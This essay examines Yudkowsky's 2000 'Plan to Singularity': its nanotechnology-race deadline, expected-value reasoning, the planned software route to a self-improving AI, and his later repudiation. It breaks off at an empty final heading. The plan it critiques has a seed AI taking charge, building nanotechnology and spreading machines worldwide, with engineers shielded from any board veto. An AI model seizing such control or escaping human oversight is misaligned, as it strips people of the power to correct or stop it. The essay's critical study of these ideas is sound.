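# Yudkowsky's "The Plan to Singularity" and its later repudiation

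## What the document was and why it set a deadline of 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* is a book-length web document about how to build an artificial intelligence smarter than any human by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He published it on January 1, 2000, when he was 20. At the time, he feared that humanity would wipe itself out with a different technology before anyone got such a machine to work. He later did as much as anyone to spread the fear that the machine itself could kill everybody.

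Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary. The plan uses "Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than any human's. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, popularized the word. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so Yudkowsky's target is at the early end of Vinge's range. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, and it uses each improvement to make further ones until it passes human ability. Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in *Engines of Creation*, would use machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read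 and improve, and Yudkowsky hoped that volunteers would build the core of the AI this way.

Yudkowsky worked out much of this while arguing on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would free humans from ageing, death and the limits of the brain. A separate list served the "Singularitarians". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion piece with the same date as the plan, reserved that name for people who think a smarter-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to create one. The name had previously also covered people who merely expected one.

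The plan grew out of a note that Yudkowsky made before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he thought he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". He had published a design for a seed AI the year before, and had since collected ideas for a new programming language, Flare. He now saw a chain of software projects leading from the language to the seed AI. By October he was imagining the last day of the project hour by hour. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a hoped-for morning in January 2008 when a "Singularity Institute" starts a seed AI on the world's spare computing power. The AI begins to rewrite itself wholesale at 9 a.m. and takes over a small nanotechnology lab in the basement at 10. At 2 p.m. the Singularity happens across the planet, before anyone has had time to panic.

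Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan on 1 January in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." The plan was 403 kilobytes as a single file. Among other things, it proposed founding an institute, which was established in July 2000. The surviving version, 1.0.10, dates from 25 April 2001 and opens with a note, written after the institute was founded, that calls much of the plan obsolete.

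### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky set the deadline at 2010 because he estimated that AI would have to arrive by then to beat nanotechnology. He guessed that it would arrive in 2020 if nobody intervened. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning a description of how to change the future.

To find the deadline he used a measure that he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if progress went on at its present pace and no other key technology came first. The date for AI therefore assumes that programmers get no help from computers built by nanotechnology, and the date for uploading assumes that nobody has nanotechnology to work on brains with. Yudkowsky described the numbers in the plan as his own best guesses:

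| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Devices that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| Useful work from people neurologically modified as children | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

The nanotechnology date was the best supported, though the support was limited. *Wired* had quoted Drexler in 1995 as predicting 2015. Yudkowsky interpolated between such expert guesses, adjusted for later news, and arrived at a probability curve that gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with the halfway point at 2012. Reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the halfway point to 2010, or perhaps earlier. In July 1999, *Re: IA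 vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had still given 2015 for nanotechnology, along with the same dates as the plan for AI (2020) and uploading (2040). The gap that AI had to make up therefore grew from five years to ten, although the estimate for AI had not changed.

A date for nanotechnology is a deadline only if disaster follows soon after. Yudkowsky thought it would, though he admitted that he found the steps hard to picture. He expected powerful organisations to develop the military uses at full speed while keeping everyone else out, and then to exploit their lead through blackmail or attack. Meanwhile individuals inside and outside those organisations would try to hack in or seize control. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably end up as casualties, and saw a significant chance that humanity would die out entirely, perhaps along with all other life in the Solar System. (An accident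 worried him less. He thought "grey goo", a runaway outbreak of self-copying machines, both less likely and less deadly than war.)

His main comparison was with the Cold War. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that weapons made by nanotechnology lack them. A January 1999 post to the list, *Re: Major Technologies*, suggests what those limitations might be. Nanoweapons would be far more destructive than nuclear ones, a country could develop them with less visible warning, and whoever struck first would have an advantage. Deterrence would then fail, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. Yudkowsky also cited "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper by Mark Gubrud in the archive of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit devoted to nanotechnology. Gubrud argues that if AI fully automates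 weapons production, roughly equal rivals each feel pressure to begin their build-up first, and once large forces are in close contact at sea and in space, the advantage goes to whoever shoots first.

In a March 2000 message, Yudkowsky wished a correspondent luck in trying to prevent nanowar but added that the task was hopeless in the long run. One of his rules for thinking about the future was to assume that at least one person in any large group will do what one fears.

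So some greater intelligence had to arrive first, and AI was the only route that looked quick enough. It was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. Yudkowsky had explained in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that the surgical methods for improving living brains needed years of lead time and, to be really effective, had to begin in infancy.

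One list member, who signed as den Otter, disagreed and wanted research to concentrate on uploading, with everyone in the project uploaded at the same moment so that nobody got ahead. Yudkowsky replied in the July 1999 message that ordinary people would not have access to uploading until 2060. He argued that waiting for it would require holding off nanowar for 45 years, stopping him from writing an AI for 40, and keeping dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

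### Choosing by expected value

Behind the deadline stood a general method, which Yudkowsky called navigation and described as the art of choosing between futures. It is ordinary expected-value reasoning. List the possible futures, give each a value, estimate how probable each one is under every available action, and take the action with the highest total:

Value of an action = sum, over all futures, of (probability of the future given the action) × (value of the future)

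The plan contains an example with probabilities but no values. Action 1 leads to nanowar with a probability of 30% and to a Singularity with 50%. Action 2 leads to nanowar with 20% and to a Singularity with 45%. Suppose, for illustration, that a Singularity is worth +1, nanowar −1 and anything else 0. Then:

- Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20
- Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

Action 2 is the better choice, although it makes a Singularity less likely. To see how far this depends on the invented values, let nanowar be *c* times as bad as a Singularity is good. Action 1 is then worth 0.50 − 0.30*c* and action 2 is worth 0.45 − 0.20*c*, so action 2 is better whenever *c* is more than one half. Anyone who thinks human extinction is at least as bad as a Singularity is good puts *c* at 1 or more, well above that threshold, and will choose action 2.

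Assigning zero value to "anything else" is also a choice. Futures with neither event have a probability of 20% under action 1 and 35% under action 2. In Yudkowsky's view these futures are not final outcomes, because the present state of the world has to end in either self-destruction or better minds. If a world that still has both possibilities ahead of it is worth *v*, action 2 is better whenever 0.10*c* + 0.15*v* is greater than 0.05, so any positive *v* strengthens the case for action 2.

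Yudkowsky said he had never done the sums. He took two rules of thumb from the formula: an action matters to the extent that it shifts a probability, and a shift matters in proportion to the difference in value between the two futures. He applied them to people who preferred a Singularity through uploading to one through AI. Even if they were right that uploaded humans would make nicer superhuman minds, he argued, sabotaging AI projects would be a mistake, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He said navigation was the wrong tool when small changes in one's picture of the world would change the advice.

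### How much the argument can bear

The 2010 deadline depends on one guessed date for the arrival of nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky mentions a different forecast, made by plotting the smallest scale at which engineers could manipulate materials. The line reached single atoms around 2035. Yudkowsky set this forecast aside because microscopes could already move individual atoms, and guessed "no later than 2010" instead. If he had accepted 2035, there would have been no race, because he expected AI by 2020 even without hurrying.

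Nobody had built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by 2020. Yudkowsky had given that outcome at most a 5% chance. Garfinkel counts the forecast among Yudkowsky's clear failures, but acknowledges that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made it.

A weaker form of the argument does not depend on the date being right. Yudkowsky granted in the plan that both technologies might develop more slowly, but argued that nobody could count on having until 2020. If there is a fair chance that nanotechnology would arrive before an AI developed without hurry, then hurrying the AI adds some safety. That seems right, but hurrying is worthwhile only if it has few drawbacks of its own.

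CRNS dates also leave out, by design, the effect of one technology on another. Nanotechnology should help AI by making enormously powerful computers possible. If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky's favoured fallback was to have a "brute-force" seed AI, which would use massive search to compensate for its lack of cleverness, designed in advance and to switch it on as soon as such computers existed. In the March 2000 message he said he needed at least 10^17 operations per second on 10^14 bytes of memory, and that brute force would probably take 10^21 operations per second on 10^16 bytes. He also wanted nanowar held off for at least a couple of years after such computers were invented. The real deadline was therefore the outbreak of that war, which would come some unknown time after the invention. His plans for missing that deadline included self-sufficient space stations to preserve the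 species and, in case the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war first, an archive of AI research in Australia for the survivors.

Yudkowsky's own account gives a further reason to be suspicious of the argument. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled that he first noticed the danger in 1997 or 1998, during a debate in which other enthusiasts claimed that defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He pointed out that diamond walls do not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that he should go full steam ahead on AI, as he had already been planning to do, "but now, with a different reason". This does not refute the argument, but it makes it less surprising that the numbers came out as they did.

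The plan's most important premise is about values. Yudkowsky defined the Singularitarians' goal as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as an event that sterilised the Earth and ended intelligent life in the Solar System, though a war with billions of deaths would count as "at least a partial failure". Because this definition of success is so broad, almost any Singularity would meet it, and sooner is nearly always better. Yudkowsky stated in the plan that humanity was in no position to be picky about which kind it got.

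den Otter had attacked exactly this point the previous spring. The message that den Otter (1999) answers in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%, with nanowar before 2015 and a seed AI in 2020 as the realistic dates. Yudkowsky offered those odds as his reason for not being choosy. den Otter replied that he was overrating nanotechnology, a fairly dumb tool in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underrating minds beyond human comprehension, at whose mercy everyone else would live. A rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until able to transcend personally, and would meanwhile move to Mars. As a policy this is hardly more practical than mass uploading, and it is frankly selfish. Yudkowsky had also anticipated part of it: nobody could be certain, he wrote, that superhuman minds descended from AI would be less friendly than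 those descended from people.

But den Otter's objection holds even without the selfishness. Suppose the chance of a Singularity is 30% without any special effort and 50% with a rush. If the rush also halves the share of Singularities that turn out well for humanity, the chance of a good one falls by a sixth, whatever the original share was. The rush has then made things worse, even before counting the harm from the Singularities that go badly. Whether a rush would have this effect depends on how an AI gets its goals and who has a say in them.

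## The planned route: software, money and control of the AI's goals

Yudkowsky designed the chain of projects backwards, from the seed AI to something ordinary programmers could start at once. He wanted volunteers for the core software because he thought a mind was too complex for any single team with a realistic budget. Companies would pay for much of the rest because they would find it useful.

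### From a programming language to Elisson

Two series of projects were to run side by side: the Flare language and Aicore, an architecture for AI programs.

Flare Zero, a cut-down version of Flare with perhaps 50% to 80% of the intended functions, came first because it was the easiest project. It would store both programs and data as XML, a text format that labels each piece of information and makes it easy to add more labels. A person or an AI could attach notes to any part of a program, for example about its purpose. Flare was not strictly necessary, because Yudkowsky could write the first AI in an existing language, Python, but it would bring an early success, some credibility and volunteers. He had half a megabyte of notes on it but no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware".

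Aicore One, nicknamed Chrystalyn, was the first AI. Programmers would write its parts by hand, each with a meaning that a human could read off directly. Many of those parts would be domdules, or domain modules, an idea that Yudkowsky had introduced in his 1998 design. A domdule equips the AI to deal with one subject. In the plan he gave the example of cash-flow analysis without filling in the details, but for a small company its four functions might work like this:

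- **Represent:** data structures mirror the things in the subject, such as payments, dates and accounts.
- **Notice:** small pieces of code mark simple facts, for instance that one customer always pays late.
- **Understand:** the AI connects those facts with causes and goals. The late payments matter because wages fall due before the money arrives.
- **Invent:** the AI starts from a goal, such as never running out of cash, and designs a payment schedule that achieves it.

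The programmer would write only the cash-flow part, and Aicore would supply general skills such as planning and prediction. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one subject could look for them in a company's accounts after a little experience. Yudkowsky expected that, at first, two domdules would work together only if the programmer who wrote one knew about the other.

Flare One would be the complete language, with features for running a program on several processors at once. If Aicore One was ready, it would help programmers edit and debug their Flare code. At least a year later, Flare Two would build the AI into the language itself and turn the standard software libraries into domdules. The AI would know what each library was for, and could use it unaided or point out a programmer's silly mistakes.

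Aicore Two was to be a rewrite in Flare that absorbed the most popular domdules. It would come with the Planetary AI Pool, a central store through which AIs could share what they had learned. If one person's word processor found a useful shortcut, other people's could download it and try it. Yudkowsky worried that the Pool might collect all the easy improvements in the first two days and that nothing interesting would happen after that.

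The earlier stages were mostly preparation for the self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into machine code, the instructions a computer runs. After volunteers had spent years writing domdules about programs, the AI would be able to translate between any language and machine code in both directions. It could then understand every part of its own code and make itself faster.

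In Aicore Three, domdules would learn to link up with one another without people matching their labels by hand. Yudkowsky thought a Singularity might happen at this stage, but that the project would more likely produce a superbly optimized program that could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. Such a program would lack creativity, which the final project, Elisson, was supposed to add. A team of exceptional researchers would take the best Aicore, explain its whole design to it, including the reasons for each choice, and give it the goal of improving its own thinking.

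Once Elisson showed flashes of real intelligence, the institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, at a couple of million dollars. If that was not powerful enough, the team would continue its research and try again on a better one. Otherwise, the AI would take charge and develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would then spread across the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

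### Programming as the first market, and Eurisko as the evidence

Yudkowsky distrusted the usual pitch to investors, that AI would replace human experts, and wanted to sell a tool for writing software instead. He argued that people have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a programmer is like a blind painter working pixel by pixel, and an AI with a built-in sense for code should help enormously. By his figures, information technology was half of all capital spending in the United States, so such a tool could save a lot of money. As the AI got better at working on other people's programs, it would also get closer to improving its own. AI did later become a programming tool, though through very different technical methods.

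His evidence that hand-built parts could together produce intelligence came mainly from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries and to look for new heuristics. It worked in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and the design of fleets for *Traveller*, a game of space combat. According to a LessWrong article, it won a *Traveller* competition two years running, although the organisers changed the rules a week before the second one. Yudkowsky called Eurisko "the best existing example of a seed AI". He considered it the only real attempt at an artificial mind, which reassured him because it meant the field had no long history of failure to explain.

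Published work on Eurisko was already less encouraging. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explained that his earlier program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to Lisp code, which worked because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. When he applied the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. He got further only after designing a new notation in which a small change to one heuristic usually produced another meaningful one. Lenat had therefore supplied part of what made the program look clever. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown described discovering heuristics as much harder than anyone had first realised.

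Eurisko's result on self-modification matters most for the plan. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control code where the program could rewrite it, but reported that its attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs", partly because it did not know enough about programming. Yudkowsky could fairly have replied that Flare and the programming domdules would supply this knowledge. But in that case Eurisko shows why a seed AI would need them, and gives no evidence that they would be enough.

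After partly rebuilding AM and Eurisko at MIT, Haase (1987) offered an explanation in *Discovery Systems* of why such programs stall. A program can keep discovering things only if it can use each new concept as material for the next. AM reached the idea of number through a procedure that could not work on its own output, so it never made a second advance of that kind. Lenat himself had to recognise the result as numbers. Yudkowsky feared much the same fate for the AI Pool.

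Eurisko also needed a lot of human help. Lenat would leave it to run overnight and sometimes remove errors or unpromising heuristics in the morning, according to an Alignment Forum article. According to the LessWrong article, people had to enter many concepts and starting rules by hand for each new subject, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a giant database of common sense. Yudkowsky proposed spreading such work over thousands of volunteers, which would have dealt with the amount of labour but not with the stalling.

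He also wrote that if Eurisko's source code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how a search in November 2023, after Lenat's death, found the code in a Stanford archive. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs. But the program was about forty years old by then, so we can infer little from its reception about what programmers would have done with it in 2000.

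### The schedule, the budget and the institute

Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero within six months to a year. Aicore One would do something impressive after two or three years, and volunteers would need another year to make it ready for business. He did not expect a substantial number of users for at least four years. If an AI gold rush had begun by then, he thought, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six". He warned that all his development times were wild guesses and declined to schedule anything beyond Flare Zero and Aicore One. He seems to have reached the six years, which had to cover the compiler and Elisson, by subtracting four from the ten years left before his 2010 deadline rather than by estimating the work.

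He put the cost of getting started at about $100,000, with $300,000 needed to be sure of surviving for three years. That would pay for one programmer on Flare and for himself on Aicore. The later stages depended on money more than on time:

| Funding | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain charitable status and apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Run one or two projects with at least two full-time developers |
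| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, and perhaps start a minimal Elisson project |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Pay for the full Elisson project and mass publicity |

These figures were guesses, and he was unsure even how many zeros they should have. He thought $10 million might be enough to get very far given unlimited time, but that only the highest level of funding offered a chance of finishing before nanowar. The starting budget would also run out before Aicore One had many users, so donors would have to give again with little evidence to judge the project by.

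Yudkowsky planned the Singularity Institute as a charity because, he argued, investors would demand secret, proprietary software, which would drive away the volunteers. He also argued that by the time a start-up had made enough money to turn to the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He expected foundations and rich individuals to provide nearly all the early money, and hoped the institute would become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's technology millionaires. He was reluctant to run it himself and asked readers to suggest a founder with more drive and charisma.

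Publicity would come in stages. The institute would first look for founders, donors, writers and very good programmers, and Yudkowsky expected to need at least 1,000 readers for every useful recruit. Next it would try to win over Silicon Valley as a whole. It would address the general public only if it had to, or once it had the resources for a public dispute. Introductory articles would leave out the most startling ideas, such as an AI taking the planet apart molecule by molecule. The rule was that a reader who later learned the full story should not feel deceived. Yudkowsky saw regulation of AI research as an obstacle and wanted the project to be able to continue despite it.

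Yudkowsky acknowledged that keeping the public out of the plan raised an ethical question, but he called the question "somewhat moot" because the idea would spread whether or not the institute spread it. That may be true of the idea in general, but the public would still not have known when the final run was about to begin.

### Why the last step would be fast

Yudkowsky expected the AI to go quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, because each redesign would make the AI better at the next one. Evolution had no such loop when it produced human intelligence, so he saw no particular reason for the AI to level off at human level. He also guessed that reaching human-level intelligence would sharply improve the AI's programming ability, just when it was using that ability on itself. If he was wrong and the AI stopped at human level, the team would have to "grit our teeth",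 announce it and hope for the best.

The loop alone does not guarantee a fast rise. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds *r* times as much as the one before. The total gain after many redesigns is then:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is one half, the total never exceeds 2 and the AI stalls. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, at a speed that depends on how long each redesign takes. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a different curve from evolution's, but that reason does not show whether *r* is above or below 1. In his forecast for Aicore Three, an AI that can improve its own code still falls short of real intelligence, and Eurisko had also stalled. The argument therefore depends on whether Elisson's extra creativity would keep the gains from shrinking, and nobody had yet built anything that could test this.

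If Yudkowsky was right about the speed, though, nobody would have much time to correct the AI once it was running. The team would have to give it the right goals, or the ability to correct its own goals, before switching it on.

### The AI's goals and who would choose them

The plan called for an "Interim Goal System" in Aicore Two and a safer version, with almost all the precautions of the final AI, in Aicore Three. Yudkowsky had been explaining the idea on the Extropians list since 1998, insisting that programmers should not give an AI its main goal and that it could work one out itself.

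His argument, as Yudkowsky set it out in February 1999, begins with an AI that has no goals. Either something is worth doing or nothing is. Let *p* be the probability that something is. The expected value of any action is then:

*p* × (value of the action if something is worth doing) + (1 − *p*) × 0

Because *p* multiplies the value of every action equally, it doesn't change which action is best, as long as *p* is above zero. The AI can therefore act as if something is worth doing without being sure of it, and start by trying to find out what.

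The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, disagreed with this whole approach. The previous December, Bostrom (1998) had proposed that programmers define a moral system and build it into the AI, since a superintelligence would understand how they meant it to apply. He replied to the argument about *p* that an AI that knows nothing about what is valuable cannot know that looking for it is a good idea, because the search itself might have terrible consequences. He also argued that a rational agent acts on the preferences it has, so one that does not care about objective values has no reason to look for them.

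The first objection is that the AI cannot rank its options unless it knows something about "the value of the action if something is worth doing". In March 1999, Yudkowsky stopped relying on objective morality and assumed only that one option in any choice is the "most correct", even if only "to the AI". This avoids a dispute about the nature of morality, but the AI still needs some way to tell which option is most correct.

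Yudkowsky had a separate and stronger argument against built-in goals, which he called "Asimov Laws" after the fixed rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. He argued that an AI told to make humans happy would also know that its programmers had told it so, and would form its own view of how much human happiness matters. The two versions of the goal could then conflict. Programmers would have to protect the original with special code, and an AI that could redesign itself might not keep that code. He thought they would do better to explain a goal and its reasons so thoroughly that it became part of everything the AI knew. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Summary*, "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates." However, a bad goal would also regenerate if it fit well with the rest of the AI's knowledge.

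Badly worded rules can also do harm. Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordered to preserve human life but given too rigid a definition of "human". It might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to change in any way, even to relieve their boredom. In the same message, from December 1998, he went much further and said it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

In the plan, Yudkowsky first answered the question of who should settle such questions with "Well, me, of course," and then said more generally that it should be whoever knows the most about the seed AI. In his nightmare scenario, the AI is ready to run, and a board of wealthy donors loses its nerve or insists on adding Asimov Laws. He did not trust a vote either, even one by the whole planet, because he considered these engineering questions. The institute would therefore publish its accounts, and its staff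 would be free to leave with the code and start again elsewhere if the board interfered.

Yudkowsky admitted that engineers might make mistakes but thought political control would be worse. This is reasonable for the detailed design, since a committee that changes a system it does not understand may well break it. Whether to run the finished AI is a different decision, and a board could refuse permission without changing the code. Yudkowsky thought refusal was dangerous chiefly because of nanowar, so his case against a veto depends on his deadline being right.

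Yudkowsky's safeguard was that someone who understood the AI intimately would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". This does not cover an engineer who is sincerely wrong, because the mistake would not look suicidal to them. The engineers' right to leave with the code protects them from the board but adds no safeguard for anyone else. Open-source development would let outsiders find faults in the early versions. But for the leading positions, he preferred committed Singularitarians, partly so that nobody would get "cold feet" on the day of the final run. This preference would tend to keep out people with doubts, who are the most likely to notice a mistake that the rest of the team shares.

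Yudkowsky himself soon gave an example of such a mistake. In September 2000, less than nine months after publishing the plan, he wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought programmers could give an AI default goals, in case life turned out to have no objective meaning. He also said that a "crystalline" goal system, the kind he had specified for Aicore Two, "could easily be dangerous". He was still confident that he could build a "Friendly AI", one whose goals are and remain good for humanity, mainly because the AI's goal system would match his own. But by his own account, he had professed only interim goals himself when he thought they were enough for an AI, so he would have passed his mistake on to the machine.

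The AI itself was supposed to be the plan's best protection against such mistakes. If it could find the right answers, errors in its original goals would not matter for long. But Bostrom had pointed out in the 1998 exchange that recognising what is good is different from being motivated to do it. An engineer who mistook one for the other would build an AI with no reason to correct the errors in its goals.

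## How the plan was dropped in 2000 and its premises rejected in 2002

Yudkowsky gave up the plan's methods after eight months because he thought he had found a cheaper way to build the same AI. He rejected the beliefs behind the plan about two years later, when he concluded that the AI he had wanted to build would have wiped out humanity.

### A cheaper way to build the same AI

The cheaper way came from a new version of Yudkowsky's 1998 design. He presented it on 18 May in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000) with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", although he had finished only some of the sections. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, who provided the first funding, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. The institute has described both co-founders as internet entrepreneurs.

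Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. Some sections were out of date because the institute now existed, and beside one of them he wrote "It's been initiated." The other changes were to the strategy itself. Yudkowsky now thought that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and the institute did not currently plan to use open-source methods. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages, instead of through the long chain of projects from Flare to Elisson. He explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow one to be built with fewer resources. If the problem proved harder than he expected, the old plan would still be a valid fallback.

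This contradicted the plan's main argument for relying on volunteers and companies, which was that the job was too big for one team. The new estimate was based only on theory, because the institute had not started writing the AI. Yudkowsky also did not suggest in his note that the old plan might have been dangerous, and he probably would not have kept it as a fallback if he had thought so.

One part of the plan, Flare, went ahead anyway. The institute began accepting donations in April 2001 and formally launched Flare's development on 23 July under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. It cancelled the project in 2003, as Timelines records.

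By then the institute was also working on Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described at nearly book length how to design such an AI. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought such safeguards would fail in the long run. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. His ideal was an AI that would do the right thing even if all of its programmers were wrong about what that was. It would do this by understanding what they had meant and improving on their philosophy, so he still hoped that the AI would correct its makers. Unlike the original plan, this approach required programmers to design that ability and give the AI something to start from.

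Sources disagree somewhat about how early this concern began. MIRI (2024), as the institute now calls itself, says in a strategy update that its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to Timelines, the mission given in the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But organisations file such forms after the year ends, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about default goals in September 2000, so the word "Friendly" may not go back to the founding in July.

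### The survival formula

Yudkowsky was still in a hurry. In January 2001 John Marlow, a member of the Extropians list, argued that nanotechnology was worth its risks but that an AI brighter than humans offered "only certain disaster". Yudkowsky replied that the world's networked computers were already powerful enough for an AI. Stopping progress would therefore not be enough, and people would have to push technology backwards and hold it there for ever. He then put humanity's prospects into a formula:

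Chance of survival = (chance that AI comes first) × (chance that Friendly AI is possible) × (chance that the first group to create AI makes it Friendly)

Haste raises the first factor, but it can lower the third, because a group in a hurry has less time to find its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that Friendly AI is certainly possible, so that the middle factor is 1:

- Without hurrying: 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.20
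- Hurrying: 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.18

Hurrying makes AI 50% more likely to arrive before nanotechnology but still leaves humanity's chance of survival slightly lower. With these figures, hurrying helps only if the builders' chance of success stays above one third. The middle factor doesn't affect the choice unless it is zero, because it multiplies both results equally. The formula also assumes that nobody survives if nanotechnology comes first. If people had a 10% chance of surviving in that case, the totals would be 0.26 without hurrying and 0.22 with it, which would further weaken the case for hurrying.

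Yudkowsky did not put numbers into the formula, but he gave a reason for thinking that haste would reduce the builders' chance of success only slightly: "I think I know how to build a Friendly AI." If that chance is 0.9 without hurrying and 0.85 with it, the formula clearly favors hurrying, by 0.51 to 0.36. The policy therefore depended on his confidence in his own design, and he had already found a serious fault in his previous one.

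### The errors he described in 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of essays, giving his younger selves names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". He wrote largely from memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he said that he could not stand to read his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". Documents from the time are therefore a better guide to the dates, and sometimes to his reasons.

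In the essays about his errors, Yudkowsky criticizes the beliefs he held in those years and the goal system he designed in 1997, but he does not name *The Plan to Singularity*. He comes closest to naming it in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, where he mentions giving up his "1999 idea of an open-source AI Manhattan Project".

Yudkowsky's oldest error was believing that any superintelligence would find out what is right and then do it. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) had written that humanity's role in the cosmos was to "become or create our successors", the same role he gave to every other technological species.

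He defended the belief by arguing that the case in which life has no meaning can be left out of the calculation. As he reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, the argument also gave him an answer to anyone who feared that a superintelligence would kill everybody. He reasoned that either killing everybody was the right thing to do, or nothing was right and so building the machine couldn't be wrong, which meant that no evidence about the AI's behaviour could count against the argument.

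Looking back, Yudkowsky noticed that the argument worked just as well if every outcome had a value of 100 instead of 0. What makes the second case drop out is that all actions score the same in it. But people can prefer some outcomes to others even if the universe is indifferent. With *p* again standing for the probability that something is objectively worth doing, the value of an action becomes:

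*p* × (its objective value) + (1 − *p*) × (its value to the people it affects)

An AI that kills everyone and one that does not will score differently on the second term, so it no longer drops out. Yudkowsky had also assumed, but never stated, that an argument able to move any mind would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". Without this assumption, he had no reason to expect the AI's conclusions to be good for anyone.

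Yudkowsky knew the standard objection that no one can get an "ought" from pure logic. He answered by classing morality with consciousness and existence as problems too hard for humans. He suspected that consciousness involved unknown physics and that the problems were linked, which gave him one more reason to build a superintelligence to solve them. His case for the project seemed to grow stronger the less he understood about morality.

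Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 when, according to his later account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realised that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. His premises allowed him to dismiss this, because respecting their wishes would not be especially right in a meaningless universe. But those people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support another one, and he had thought he could prove that nobody had a legitimate conflict of interest over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive. He began to work out what morality to give an AI as a fallback. His September 2000 message about default goals fits this account, so his memory seems accurate here.

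Yudkowsky described the next stage, which came in 2001, as a rearguard action. He treated Friendly AI as a precaution for the "unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", which let him change his mind gradually. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time repair the argument for what he was already doing. He still wanted the institute to start coding as soon as it had the money. He later thought he should have stopped and reconsidered everything that depended on the belief that AI could not be dangerous.

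The documents support part of Yudkowsky's recollection. He remembered repeating arguments against regulation and relinquishment, the policy of giving up a dangerous technology, and *Creating Friendly AI* does oppose both. But he had described the danger more plainly than he later remembered. His January 2001 formula made Friendly AI a condition of survival, and that June he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

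The 2008 essay also misdates the end of the open-source project. In it, Yudkowsky says he gave the project up in 2001, as the one adjustment he made after seeing that AI could be dangerous. The note on the plan shows that he had dropped it by September 2000, because he expected a small team to manage without it. His doubts about AI goals date from the same month and may have played some part, but he did not mention them in the note. The essay therefore makes the end of the plan look more like a response to danger than it was.

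### What an optimization process showed him

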